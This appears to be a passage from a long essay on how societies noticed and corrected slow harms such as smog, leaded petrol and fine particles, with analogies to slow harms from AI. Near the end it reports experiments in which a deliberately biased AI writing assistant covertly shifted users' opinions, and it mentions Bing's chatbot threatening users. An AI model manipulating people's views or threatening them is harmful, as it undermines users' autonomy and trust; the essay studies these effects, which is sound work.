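Competition helped break the deadlock. A 1960 California law would require exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two workable devices. The carmakers said they could not have theirs ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from other manufacturers, and the carmakers then found they could fit their own to the 1966 models. The law had given other companies a reason to develop devices, and once they had, the carmakers could no longer block the requirement by saying that no workable device existed.

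Twenty-three years had passed since the smog of 1943, and the air took even longer to improve. The region had 121 first-stage smog alerts in 1977 and none in 1999. That is discouragingly slow, given that the smog made people's eyes water and the city was rich and had a supportive newspaper. Much of the delay came from the difficulty of tracing the smog to its sources, because nobody could see ozone forming or tell which car's fumes had gone into it.

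### Leaded petrol

Lead was a harder case because children who absorbed it at ordinary levels usually had no symptoms that a parent would notice. It first began to disappear from American petrol because it disabled a car part, the catalytic converter. Most manufacturers used converters to meet the 1970 Clean Air Act's limits on emissions from new cars, and they appeared widely on 1975 models. A converter passes exhaust gases over a thin layer of platinum or a similar metal, which helps turn them into less harmful gases. Lead coats the metal and stops it working. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), created in 1970, therefore required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974.

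That would have phased out leaded petrol only as fast as people scrapped their old cars. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to make EPA act on health grounds as well, and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol gradually. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, challenged the order. A federal appeals court narrowly upheld it in 1976, ruling that EPA could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm.

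Better evidence soon came from a national health survey that ran from 1976 to 1980, while the use of lead in petrol was falling steeply. Average blood lead fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the decline in petrol lead. Paint and water pipes also exposed people to lead, but they could not easily explain such a fast decline across the whole country.

In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of children from two towns near Boston. Blood tests show only recent exposure, so the researchers measured the lead in baby teeth, where it builds up over years. The 58 children with high levels scored 4.5 IQ points lower on average than the 100 with low levels, after they allowed for differences such as the parents' IQ. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning. Critics, some of whom had worked with the lead industry, questioned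 how Needleman had selected the children and analysed the data. Later inquiries found mistakes but no misconduct, and studies of other children also linked lead to lower IQ.

The essay *Regulation Works* compares the lead industry's tactics with those of tobacco companies, which funded research to create doubt about whether smoking caused cancer. Doubt slowed regulation, but resistance also came from the government. In 1982, the Reagan administration considered relaxing the lead limits to help refiners, but EPA tightened them instead, partly because of the new blood data.

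In 1985 EPA economists calculated the costs and benefits of cutting the lead in leaded petrol by about 90%. Their estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars, were:

| Effect of the cut | Value in 1986 |
|---|---|
| Less medical care and remedial education for children | $600 million |
| Lower car maintenance costs | $914 million |
| Better fuel economy | $187 million |
| Less of other pollutants | $222 million |
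| Less illness and death from high blood pressure in adults | $5,897 million |
| Extra refining costs | −$608 million |

The link with blood pressure was new and uncertain, but even without it the benefits came to about $1.9 billion, three times the cost. The estimated benefit to children was slightly smaller than the refining costs because it left out most of the lifetime cost of a lower IQ. Drivers' savings on spark plugs and exhaust pipes therefore made up much of the economic case for protecting children's brains.

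EPA ordered the cut that March and let refiners trade lead allowances, so those that could adapt cheaply cut more. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. This is probably the best example of a society correcting a slow, diffuse harm without a disaster. But correction was easier because researchers could find a chemical marker of the lead in blood, a few manufacturers could change the fuel, and leaded petrol wrecked the expensive catalytic converters that the law had already forced carmakers to install.

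### Fine particles

By the 1970s, St Louis no longer had its old smoke, but its air still contained particles too small to see. Health researchers worry most about PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which are small enough to go deep into the lungs. In 1970, two economists published evidence that polluted American cities had higher death rates, but sceptics could reply that people in those cities might also smoke more or be poorer.

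To answer that objection, researchers needed data on each person. In the Six Cities study, a Harvard team recruited 8,111 adults in St Louis and five other places, starting in 1974. They recorded each person's age, weight, smoking, education and exposure to dust at work. They also measured air pollution in each city and tracked who died over the next 14 to 16 years. In 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported that, after adjusting for the personal differences, the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the dirtiest of the six, was 26% higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest. PM2.5 averaged about 30 micrograms per cubic metre in Steubenville, 19 in St Louis and 11 in Portage.

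No doctor could have noticed this among their own patients. Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients and ten die in a normal year. A 26% increase adds between two and three deaths, but the yearly number already varies by about three through chance alone. The patients would die of ordinary heart and lung disease. Under the formula for the probability of causation, a relative risk of 1.26 means that each death has about a 21% chance of being due to the dirtier air, which is far too low to win a civil case.

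The Six Cities study covered so few places that any unmeasured difference between Steubenville and Portage could have distorted its result. In 1995 Arden Pope and colleagues, including Dockery, tested the result in a much larger group, which the American Cancer Society had recruited in 1982 to study cancer. They followed about 552,000 adults in 151 metropolitan areas until 1989, though only 50 of the areas had measurements of fine particles. Death rates were 17% higher in the areas with the most fine particles than in those with the least. The Cancer Society study had less precise exposure data than Six Cities but covered many more places, so the same flaw was unlikely to explain both results.

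There was little public demand for a new limit, but the Clean Air Act required EPA to review its standards every five years. The agency missed the deadline for particles, the American Lung Association sued, and a court ordered EPA to finish the review. In July 1997 EPA set the first national limits on PM2.5, including an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It expected the limits to prevent about 15,000 early deaths a year. Congress had strengthened the law in the 1970s, when the environment was a popular cause, and the law still required EPA to reconsider the evidence long after most voters had moved on to other issues.

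Industry groups fought the limits. They ran advertisements warning that EPA might target barbecues and lawnmowers, and their experts argued that nobody had explained how such low doses could kill. They also demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised participants confidentiality, so it gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, for an independent reanalysis. In 2000 the institute's team put the increases in deaths at 28% for Six Cities and 18% for the Cancer Society study, almost the same as the original estimates, though it also found stronger effects among less educated people and a link with sulphur dioxide.

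The request for data was reasonable, since other scientists should be able to check research that leads to expensive rules, but it was also a useful way to delay. In January 2021, more than twenty years after the reanalysis began, EPA adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose underlying data the public could not inspect, but a court struck it down within weeks.

Correction was slow even after the standard existed. Lawsuits continued until 2001, when the Supreme Court ruled that EPA must not consider costs when it sets health standards, and EPA did not list the areas that exceeded the limit until the end of 2004. Average PM2.5 fell by roughly 40% between 2000 and 2020. Rules on acid rain and diesel engines, and a switch from coal to gas in power stations, account for some of that fall.

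### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

EPA lowered the annual limit to 12 micrograms in 2012 and kept it there in 2020. The agency then changed its position twice, as Vargas (2026) explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*. Under President Biden, it reviewed newer studies and cut the limit to 9 micrograms in 2024. Under President Trump, it first said it would write a replacement rule, which would have required public notice and comment. In November 2025 it instead asked the federal appeals court in Washington, which was already hearing a challenge from states and industry, to strike down the limit.

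EPA now argued that its own earlier review had not been thorough enough. It also said the rule had ignored costs to business, as Daly (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*. The court unanimously rejected both arguments on 26 June 2026. It held that the full review is mandatory only in the regular five-year cycle, because otherwise EPA could not respond promptly to new science, and that the ban on considering costs applies to revising a standard as well as to setting one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, argues that EPA must consider costs before deciding to act outside the normal cycle.

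EPA had also failed to list the areas that exceed the new limit, the step that obliges states to make plans for cleaner air. Health and environmental groups and ten states sued. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports that in July a judge gave the agency until 6 February 2027. EPA announced its intended list on 2 October, according to its *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS* (NAAQS stands for national ambient air quality standards). Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, adds that EPA said at the time that it did not think the standard should take effect. Some counties close to the limit may escape the list, because a common type of monitor may read too high and states can ask EPA to exclude its data.

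The courts have so far protected the limit, but not the way EPA counts the benefits of clean air. In a rule on gas turbines published on 12 January 2026, EPA said it would stop giving dollar values to the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). It still estimates what rules cost companies.

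The usual method starts from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Values in US practice are closer to $10 million. EPA expected the 2024 limit to prevent 4,500 early deaths in 2032, a benefit worth about $45 billion at that value. EPA put the net health benefits at up to $46 billion, or as much as $77 for every dollar spent, which implies costs of about $0.6 billion. Without a dollar value for health, an economic summary of the rule would consist almost entirely of the $0.6 billion in costs.

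EPA says its earlier figures gave a false sense of precision, especially now that the air is cleaner and the remaining effects are harder to estimate. A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that leaving health effects unpriced does not mean ignoring them. But Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that EPA has published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. EPA's cost estimates are uncertain too, yet the turbine analysis discusses that uncertainty in only six lines and still states the costs in dollars. The paper also rejects the suggestion that air cleaner than the legal limit is harmless, since most evidence shows no safe threshold.

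The economists have the better argument, because the public learns more from a wide range of possible benefits than from a blank. The change cannot legally justify a weaker PM2.5 limit, since EPA is not allowed to consider costs when setting it. It matters more for rules on power stations, vehicles and other sources, where much of the benefit comes from fewer particles. Another Resources for the Future analysis, *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants will cost about $780 billion through dirtier air, on top of the climate damage.

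A society can therefore lose sight of a chronic harm that it has already learned to measure. This can happen without anyone concealing the smog, because the deaths were only ever visible as an estimate.

### Was the air getting cleaner anyway?

The policy analyst Indur Goklany argued in *Clearing the Air* (1999) that histories like these give too much credit to federal law. Smoke had been declining in American cities for decades before 1970, and sulphur dioxide fell in many of them during the 1960s. Indoor air had improved even earlier, as families replaced coal and wood with gas, oil and electricity. Goklany called this pattern an "environmental transition", in which poor societies put up with pollution in order to grow, then clean up as they get richer because people want cleaner surroundings and have the technology to get them. If slow AI harms followed the same course, wealth and better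 products might correct much of the damage without a national law.

The strongest evidence that air can get cleaner without regulation is the switch from coal stoves to gas. People had a selfish reason to switch because gas was cleaner and more convenient, and even under England's smoke control programme, most of the decline in smoke happened for reasons other than local controls. But the improvements that came before federal law in the United States did not all happen without law. St Louis banned dirty coal in 1940, and California regulated exhaust in the 1960s. Goklany accepted that state and local rules had helped, and was arguing mainly against federal control.

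But not all states acted as they grew richer. *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio* (Szymanski, 2025) compares two heavily industrial states that both worried about staying competitive. New Jersey built a strong air pollution control system between 1954 and 1970, while Ohio, which had been a pioneer, fell far behind. Szymanski looks for the explanation in the institutions each state had inherited. Wealth may have made cleaner air affordable, but a state still needed an agency with the power to require it.

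Goklany's account also works much better for smoke than for pollution from cars. Americans got richer throughout the 1950s and 1960s, but they burned more lead in petrol. Catalytic converters were new technology, but carmakers fitted them because the law required lower emissions. A driver who paid for one got almost none of the benefit, because the cleaner air was shared with everyone else.

*Regulation Works* argues, contrary to Goklany, that polluters changed only when pollution became costly to them. That is about right for cars but too strong for home heating, because a family that pays for gas heating enjoys the cleaner air at home, while most of the benefit of a driver's cleaner car goes to other people. Someone who wants correct answers will likewise pay for a more accurate AI system. A publisher who fills a website with cheap, unchecked AI text is closer to the driver, because most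 of the harm falls on other people.

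## Do disasters or measurements change policy? Quantitative studies

To find out how often disasters lead to laws, researchers have to list disasters first and then check what governments did after each one, rather than rely on cases like the London and Donora smogs. They have to test the effect of measurements on policy the same way, because few histories cover measurements that everyone ignored.

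### Fifteen American communities

*This year's extreme fires and floods may change what Americans think* (Giordono, Boudet and Zanocco, 2021) describes a study of 15 US communities where a flood, tornado, wildfire or other extreme weather event had killed at least four people. The researchers picked the communities from official records of weather damage, without regard to what happened next. They read 4,610 newspaper articles and 203 opinion pieces published in the year after the events, and interviewed 164 officials, emergency workers and community leaders.

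*Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy* (Rosbach) describes a study of fifteen communities, some of which changed their policies. Fifteen cases are too few for most statistical methods, so the researchers looked for combinations of conditions shared by the communities that acted. Communities prepared for future disasters only after a high-impact event, meaning one with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration, but such an event was not enough by itself. Democratic-leaning communities acted if the local media also focused on the event. Republican-leaning ones acted if they had also been through other unusual weather, and they often did so without discussing climate change.

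Most of the changes were modest: communities built levees, firebreaks and tornado shelters, bought snowploughs and agreed emergency plans with their neighbours. Oregon State University's *Partisanship and event characteristics shape climate change discussions after extreme weather* reports that nine of the 15 communities publicly discussed a link with climate change, but Rosbach notes that the researchers found no local laws to limit carbon emissions. Olson's theory would predict this, since a tornado shelter protects the town that pays for it, while lower emissions mostly benefit people elsewhere. A community can therefore respond sensibly to a disaster without addressing the slow harm behind it.

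The study had no comparison group of communities that had no extreme weather, so some of these towns might have built their shelters anyway. And because every event had killed people, the study can't show how communities respond to a harm with no identifiable victims.

### Thirteen Swiss floods

Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020, using fixed thresholds for how rare, dangerous and widespread or costly a flood had to be. They also read the country's flood laws and found three changes in its whole approach. In the 1870s the national government took charge of river engineering, in 1991 a new law gave land-use planning priority over engineering, and in the 2000s flood protection merged with environmental and economic policy. They linked these changes to the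 floods of 1868, 1987 and 2005, and did not link any of the other ten floods to a change of that size.

Those three floods were also the costliest, each causing damage of at least 1.3 billion Swiss francs at recent values. If cost were unrelated to policy change, the chance that they would be the three costliest of the 13 floods would be 1 in 286. Deaths seem to have mattered much less. The 1910 flood killed 27 people and led only to minor revisions, while the floods of 1987 and 2005 killed eight and six. Press coverage doesn't explain the difference, since the 1987 flood received little.

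A flood's cost alone was not enough to change policy. Before each of the three changes, influential people already wanted the new approach. Environmentalists, for example, had been gaining ground for decades before the 1987 flood. The 1876 flood cost more than 800 million francs, but it struck when reformers were already getting the national powers they wanted, so they had little left to demand.

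The link between flood and policy is weakest for 2005. The government had already set up a national body on natural hazards in 1997 and issued new flood guidelines in 2001, so the flood may only have confirmed a change that was under way. Glaus and colleagues also relied on historians' accounts to connect floods with laws. Historians are more likely to look for the consequences of a costly flood, which makes the 1 in 286 figure weaker evidence than it seems.

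Birkland's comparison of disaster types in the United States also suggests that organised groups with proposals ready matter. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers pressed Congress for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes also did enormous damage, but no comparable group of experts used them to promote prevention, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

### Disasters in 85 countries

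Even if few floods transform a country's policy, countries that suffer more disasters might still prepare better for the next one. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 85 countries. Under a United Nations agreement, governments had scored their own progress on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk, from 1 to 5. The study checked whether countries' average scores improved more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 if, in the earlier period, they had suffered more disasters, or more severe ones, than was usual for them.

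About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but the countries hit hardest by disasters improved no more than the rest. The correlation between disaster severity and improvement was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above normal. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase, while Japan's did not change, despite losses that included those from the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

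Governments graded themselves, so the scores could hide a real effect. A disaster can reveal that a warning system never worked, and a candid official might then lower the country's score even as the government began to fix the problem. Eight years is also a short time in which to look for policy change, since eight years after Donora the United States had set up little more than a research programme in response.

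Studies of climate policy have had similar results. In the podcast interview *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change* (Grossmann, 2023), the political scientist Sam Rowan reports that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters seem to have led to climate reforms at any level of government worldwide. The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?* describes a study of national policies from 2008 to 2017 that found an effect, but apparently a short-lived one.

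Public opinion responds weakly too. Peter Howe, who reviewed the research, told Grossmann that people tend to buy flood insurance after a flood and then lose interest. In 2019, California power companies cut off electricity to avoid starting wildfires. People who had lost power became more likely to plan to buy a petrol generator and less likely to plan to buy an electric car, but their views on climate policy did not change. People sometimes protect themselves from a harm in ways that add to it. Readers overwhelmed by machine-written articles might similarly ask a chatbot to summarise them.

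These averages could hide a few disasters with large effects, and the Swiss floods suggest when those might occur. The averages are still evidence against the simple idea that a society will correct a slow harm once it has suffered enough.

### Warning shots and treaties

Many people who worry about AI expect a *warning shot*, a smaller disaster or near miss that makes people act against a larger danger. AI companies operate across borders, so part of the response would probably have to be international. Past disasters have led to international agreements in some cases but not in others.

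The most encouraging case is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. Within five months, governments agreed on two treaties, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on providing emergency help. Fallout had spread across much of Europe, and nobody could seriously dispute where it came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member.

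Other nuclear accidents led to weaker international responses. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to reforms in the United States but no treaty, since it had harmed no other country. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan.

Epidemics have also been inconsistent in changing policy. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments strengthened the existing international health rules. The Ebola outbreak of 2014 led to no new binding agreement. COVID-19 led to a pandemic treaty, which the World Health Organization's members adopted in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation, but the treaty has no means of enforcement and the United States is not taking part.

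A treaty seems more likely if the harm crosses borders and has a clear cause, and if a trusted institution, a workable remedy and a shared political interest already exist. AI currently has no equivalent of the atomic energy agency, and investigators might struggle to tell whether a model, its user or an attacker caused an accident. But these five conditions come from a handful of well-known events, and with so many conditions to choose from, an analyst can explain almost any outcome afterwards. The events are weaker evidence than the Swiss floods, which researchers selected by a fixed rule.

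A more basic objection is that calling an event a "warning shot" is an interpretation. In a near miss, the worst didn't happen, so one person can conclude that the danger is real and another that the safeguards worked. People still argue this way about the Cold War's nuclear near misses. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. People already worried about AI saw a system behaving in ways its developers had not intended. Many others found the threats funny because the chatbot could not carry them out, and treated them as a minor fault that Microsoft could fix.

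Even deaths might not settle the argument. If an AI system running intensive-care equipment killed patients in several hospitals, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and their lawyers might prefer those explanations to the correct one. By the time investigators identified the AI system as the cause, much of the public might have stopped following the story.

This is a strong objection to relying on an event alone to persuade people, but it doesn't show that events never persuade anyone. An event is harder to dismiss if people have said in advance what would change their minds, or if they have good figures to compare it with, as London had in 1952. An accident can also be useful without changing anyone's mind about the danger. Air-crash investigators find out exactly what failed so that engineers can prevent it from happening again, but they need to examine the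 wreckage to do this.

In the case of the ozone hole, which people could neither see nor feel, a measurement had the effect on policy that people usually expect from a disaster. British scientists announced the hole in 1985, after their instruments in Antarctica recorded a steep fall in ozone. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had established what caused the hole. Chemists had warned since 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Negotiations were already under way, and DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had come to accept limits.

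### Automatic monitors in China

Measurements are much less useful if the people who report them have a reason to alter them. China's central government relied on local officials for air pollution figures, but also judged those officials partly by the figures. As part of its "war on pollution", it replaced their reports with monitors that sent readings automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the switch to estimate how misleading the old figures were.

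Their method, *regression discontinuity*, looks for a sudden jump at a known point. A city might report about 100 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre just before its monitoring becomes automatic and about 135 just after. The city's cars, factories and stoves didn't all become dirtier overnight, so the new monitoring most likely explains the jump. Researchers measure the jump by fitting one line to the readings before the switch and another to those after it, then calculating the gap between the lines on the day of the switch. A change in the weather could also produce a jump in one city, but cities switched on different days, so such effects should largely cancel out.

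Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the old figures had left out about a quarter of the pollution (35 ÷ 135 ≈ 26%). In a 2020 version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues reported that the gap was larger in poorer cities and in cities where the air was actually dirtier. Tampering would explain this pattern more easily than new equipment simply giving higher readings than old equipment.

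Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after the switch. People had learned how bad the air was, though it had not suddenly become worse.

Panle Barwick and colleagues studied how residents of Chinese cities responded when the cities began publishing pollution readings in real time in 2013 and 2014. People went out less on polluted days and spent more on protection such as air purifiers. A given amount of pollution then caused fewer deaths than before, and the researchers valued this benefit at far more than the programme cost. This is societal correction through habits, and it can happen before the air gets any cleaner. But it does much more for people who can buy a purifier and stay indoors, such as office workers, than for people who have to work outside, such as street vendors.

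### Monitors at US embassies

In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing installed a PM2.5 monitor and began posting hourly readings on Twitter. The readings were for Americans living in the city, but Chinese residents started following them too. In November 2010 the account posted a reading labeled "Crazy Bad", a label its programmers had written as a joke for a level they never expected to see.

Hasan and Myllyvirta, in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*, credit the embassy's air-quality readings with setting off public demands that led to a national clean-air plan and a much larger monitoring network. But the plan appeared in September 2013, eight months after an exceptionally bad smog in Beijing, so we can't separate the effect of the measurements from that of the smog using Beijing's case.

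The United States later installed more than 50 monitors around the world, which made a better test possible. In *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*, Jha and Nauze (2022) studied 466 cities, 50 of them with embassy monitors, and compared changes in pollution in cities that received a monitor with changes in cities that did not. For example, if PM2.5 fell from 60 to 52 micrograms per cubic metre in a city with a monitor, and from 60 to 55 in similar cities without one, the monitor's estimated effect would be a fall of 3 micrograms. They used satellite data to measure the air the same way in every city, including before the monitors arrived.

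Jha and Nauze estimated that the embassy monitors reduced PM2.5 by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. In the median city, the reduction in early deaths was worth about $127 million in 2019. Hasan and Myllyvirta explain that this estimate counts only people within 10 kilometres of the embassy, and corresponds to about 303 deaths avoided. If the whole city benefited, the estimates rise to $465 million and 895 deaths avoided.

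Diplomats' pay offers a partial check on these results. The United States pays its diplomats extra for living in difficult places, and air pollution is one factor it considers. After a monitor arrived, this extra pay fell by $33,971 a year at the median embassy, relative to comparable cities. A monitor cost $9,712 a year. The pay figures don't depend on satellites, but they aren't completely independent evidence if officials used the new readings to set the pay.

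The main doubt is whether the embassy cities were already improving. The State Department did not choose them at random, and if it favoured places whose governments were starting to take pollution seriously, the comparison would attribute the effects of those governments' work to the monitors. Researchers can check whether both groups of cities had similar trends beforehand, but they can't rule out a clean-up that happened to begin around the same time as the monitoring. The estimated effect grew over the years, which could mean that officials responded gradually or that the two groups were diverging for other reasons. The estimate is plausible but less certain than the 35% jump in China, which occurred as soon as the monitoring changed.

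### Public and private complaints

Monitoring reduces pollution only if someone acts on the readings. Mark Buntaine and colleagues ran a randomised trial in China to test whether citizens' complaints could make regulators act. When firms broke pollution limits, volunteers complained about some of them privately and about others publicly on social media. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025), from the University of Chicago's Energy and Environment Lab, reports that public complaints reduced firms' violations by 60% and the concentration of sulphur dioxide in their emissions by 12%. Private complaints had less effect.

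Violations can fall by much more than emissions do, because a firm that is 5% over its limit can stop violating it by cutting its emissions by about 5%.

Public and private complaints gave regulators similar information, but other people could see the public ones. Buntaine and colleagues concluded that this visibility changed regulators' incentives, because officials who had reason to put economic growth first now also had to worry about public unrest. Regulators made more effort when the researchers added likes and shares to a complaint, which supports this conclusion.

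Random assignment makes this trial stronger causal evidence than the embassy study. But the trial concerned named firms that had exceeded legal limits, in a country that already measured their emissions continuously. A citizen who thinks AI is making the news less reliable has no legal limit to cite and often can't name a firm responsible.

Where officials don't fear unrest, pressure can come from investors. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen studied US companies whose share prices fell most when figures on their toxic emissions became public. Those companies later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries.

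### Why Delhi is still polluted

Delhi has about 40 official air monitors, and the Indian press reports their readings throughout the winter smog season. Yet the city's PM2.5 averages around 100 micrograms per cubic metre over a year, two and a half times India's legal limit and more than three times the level in Steubenville, the dirtiest city in the Six Cities study. A reduction of 2 to 4 micrograms, like the one Jha and Nauze estimated, would be hard to notice there.

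Researchers know the main sources of Delhi's pollution, which include vehicles, industry, dust, power stations, household fires and burning crop stubble. Many of these are outside the city, where Delhi's government has no authority. Farmers in Punjab and Haryana burn stubble because it clears a field cheaply and quickly before the next sowing, and politicians there have little to gain by punishing them. In 2021 India's parliament gave a commission powers over air quality across the region, but the commission still depends heavily on state governments to carry out its orders.

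*Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* discusses a 2017 review by Frederico Finan and colleagues, which found that monitoring usually works only if the people who receive the information have both the incentive and the ability to act on it. Delhi's residents have the incentive but can't vote in Punjab. Punjab's government is better able to act, but much of the benefit would go to people in other states.

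### After the embassy data stopped

On 4 March 2025 the US government stopped publishing its embassies' air quality readings. Hasan and Myllyvirta report that the State Department blamed a lack of funds but told embassies to keep the monitors running in case publication could resume. A former US climate official called the cost of maintaining the system "trivial". About 70 monitors had been operating in 50 countries. Six of those lost all access to air quality data, and another 28 lost access to government readings accurate enough for regulation. Cheap sensors are still available in many places, but their owners need accurate monitors to calibrate them.

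The shutdown could eventually provide a second test of the embassy monitors' effect. If publishing the readings was keeping pollution down, air in the affected cities should gradually become worse than in similar cities, unless their governments have since set up reliable monitors or made lasting changes.

The Energy and Environment Lab's researchers are trying a cheaper substitute, using satellite-based forecasts to post daily PM2.5 alerts on X for Chiang Mai, Guatemala City, Kanpur, Kigali and Kolkata. The forecasts cover squares about 40 kilometres across, so they can miss the most polluted neighbourhoods. When pollution spikes, the posts tag some of the city's most influential users. Sunday posts give the number of cigarettes that would do similar harm.

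In about three months, the pilot's 425 posts received roughly 70,000 views, but about 53,000 of those went to two posts that the researchers promoted with X's "boosting" feature. The others averaged about 39 views each and received almost no replies. So far the researchers have measured only views and replies, not whether the air became cleaner. They plan to encourage followers to pressure local regulators. That would make the project more like the Chinese trial, in which each complaint named a polluter and someone with the power to stop it.

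## Controlled experiments on noticing slow change and on AI's influence

Publishing a measurement does little good if people miss the trend in it. Researchers can test how easily people see a trend by showing them the same change in different forms. They can also expose people to AI, then check whether it changed them and whether they noticed.

### Noticing a slow change

Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2025) got the idea for their experiments from a lake in Princeton, New Jersey. Their paper, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, explains that the town had escaped the floods and wildfires that make climate change obvious elsewhere. But Liu, then a student there, learned from residents and old newspapers that skating on the lake had declined steeply over a century.

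In one experiment, 766 Americans learned about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating. Some saw a graph of each year's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The two graphs had equally strong trends. According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, people who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.5 among those who saw the lake record. When 235 people saw data from five real lakes, the ratings were 6.7 and 7.8. People who saw the lake record also thought the temperature had risen more, although their graph contained no temperatures.

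A third experiment, with 392 people, suggests that a yes-or-no record makes a slow trend easier to notice partly by making it look more abrupt than it was. When asked whether the pattern had shifted at some point, 73% of people who saw the lake record said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperatures. Neither graph contained a sudden shift, and the lake had gradually frozen less often.

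The effect was only about one point out of ten, and participants saw eighty years of data at once, which people living through those years could not. Still, the finding suggests a practical way to report a slow AI harm. A town could record each year whether a reporter attended its council's budget meeting. Residents would probably grasp this more easily than a falling index of information quality.

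People may also redefine a problem as it becomes more or less common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not. In further experiments, people did the same even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. People also widened their idea of a threatening face and of an unethical research proposal as these became rarer.

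One experiment with 22 students tested how people judge something that becomes more common, as a growing harm does. Those who saw the share of blue dots rise from 6% to 50% became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. If people judge writing the same way, readers who see more and more sloppy AI text may come to call less of it sloppy. The same tendency could help once a harm starts to decline, because people would keep complaining about what was left.

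The participants were small groups of Harvard students, and the result depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most visual search experiments have found the opposite: people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Checking the work of a chatbot that is nearly always right may be more like a visual search than like sorting dots. If so, people would be more likely to miss each remaining error as the chatbot improved.

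*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) is an observational study of how people respond to changes in the weather, since researchers can't change a county's weather for ten years. It used 2.18 billion tweets posted in the United States between 2014 and 2016 to compare places that had similar weather at the time but different weather in earlier years. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually hot or cold, but this effect was much weaker if they had already had several years of similar temperatures. Their idea of normal weather seemed to be based on the weather two to eight years earlier.

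People had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures but had not adapted to them. Moore and colleagues scored the mood of tweets that weren't about the weather from the words in them, and extreme temperatures still lowered it after five to ten years of exposure.

Twitter users are not typical of the public, and some may have grown bored with the subject while still remembering what the weather used to be like. But if people keep resetting their idea of normal this quickly, even rapid warming would be hard to notice. Moore and colleagues project that, under high emissions, an average of 26% of years this century would seem cooler than normal.

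### Opinions that shift unnoticed

Changes in opinion are harder to check than changes in the weather, because few people keep a record of their own opinions. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments on whether a writing assistant could change people's opinions without their noticing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how 2,582 people wrote short essays, some with an AI system that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers had instructed the system to favour one side.

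In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those who received AI suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. About 30% of them accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted too. Reading the AI's arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information alone does not explain the shift.

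In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions, then weeks later had them write about topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who had its help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Telling people about the bias made no difference, whether before or after they wrote.

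*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. People with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI.

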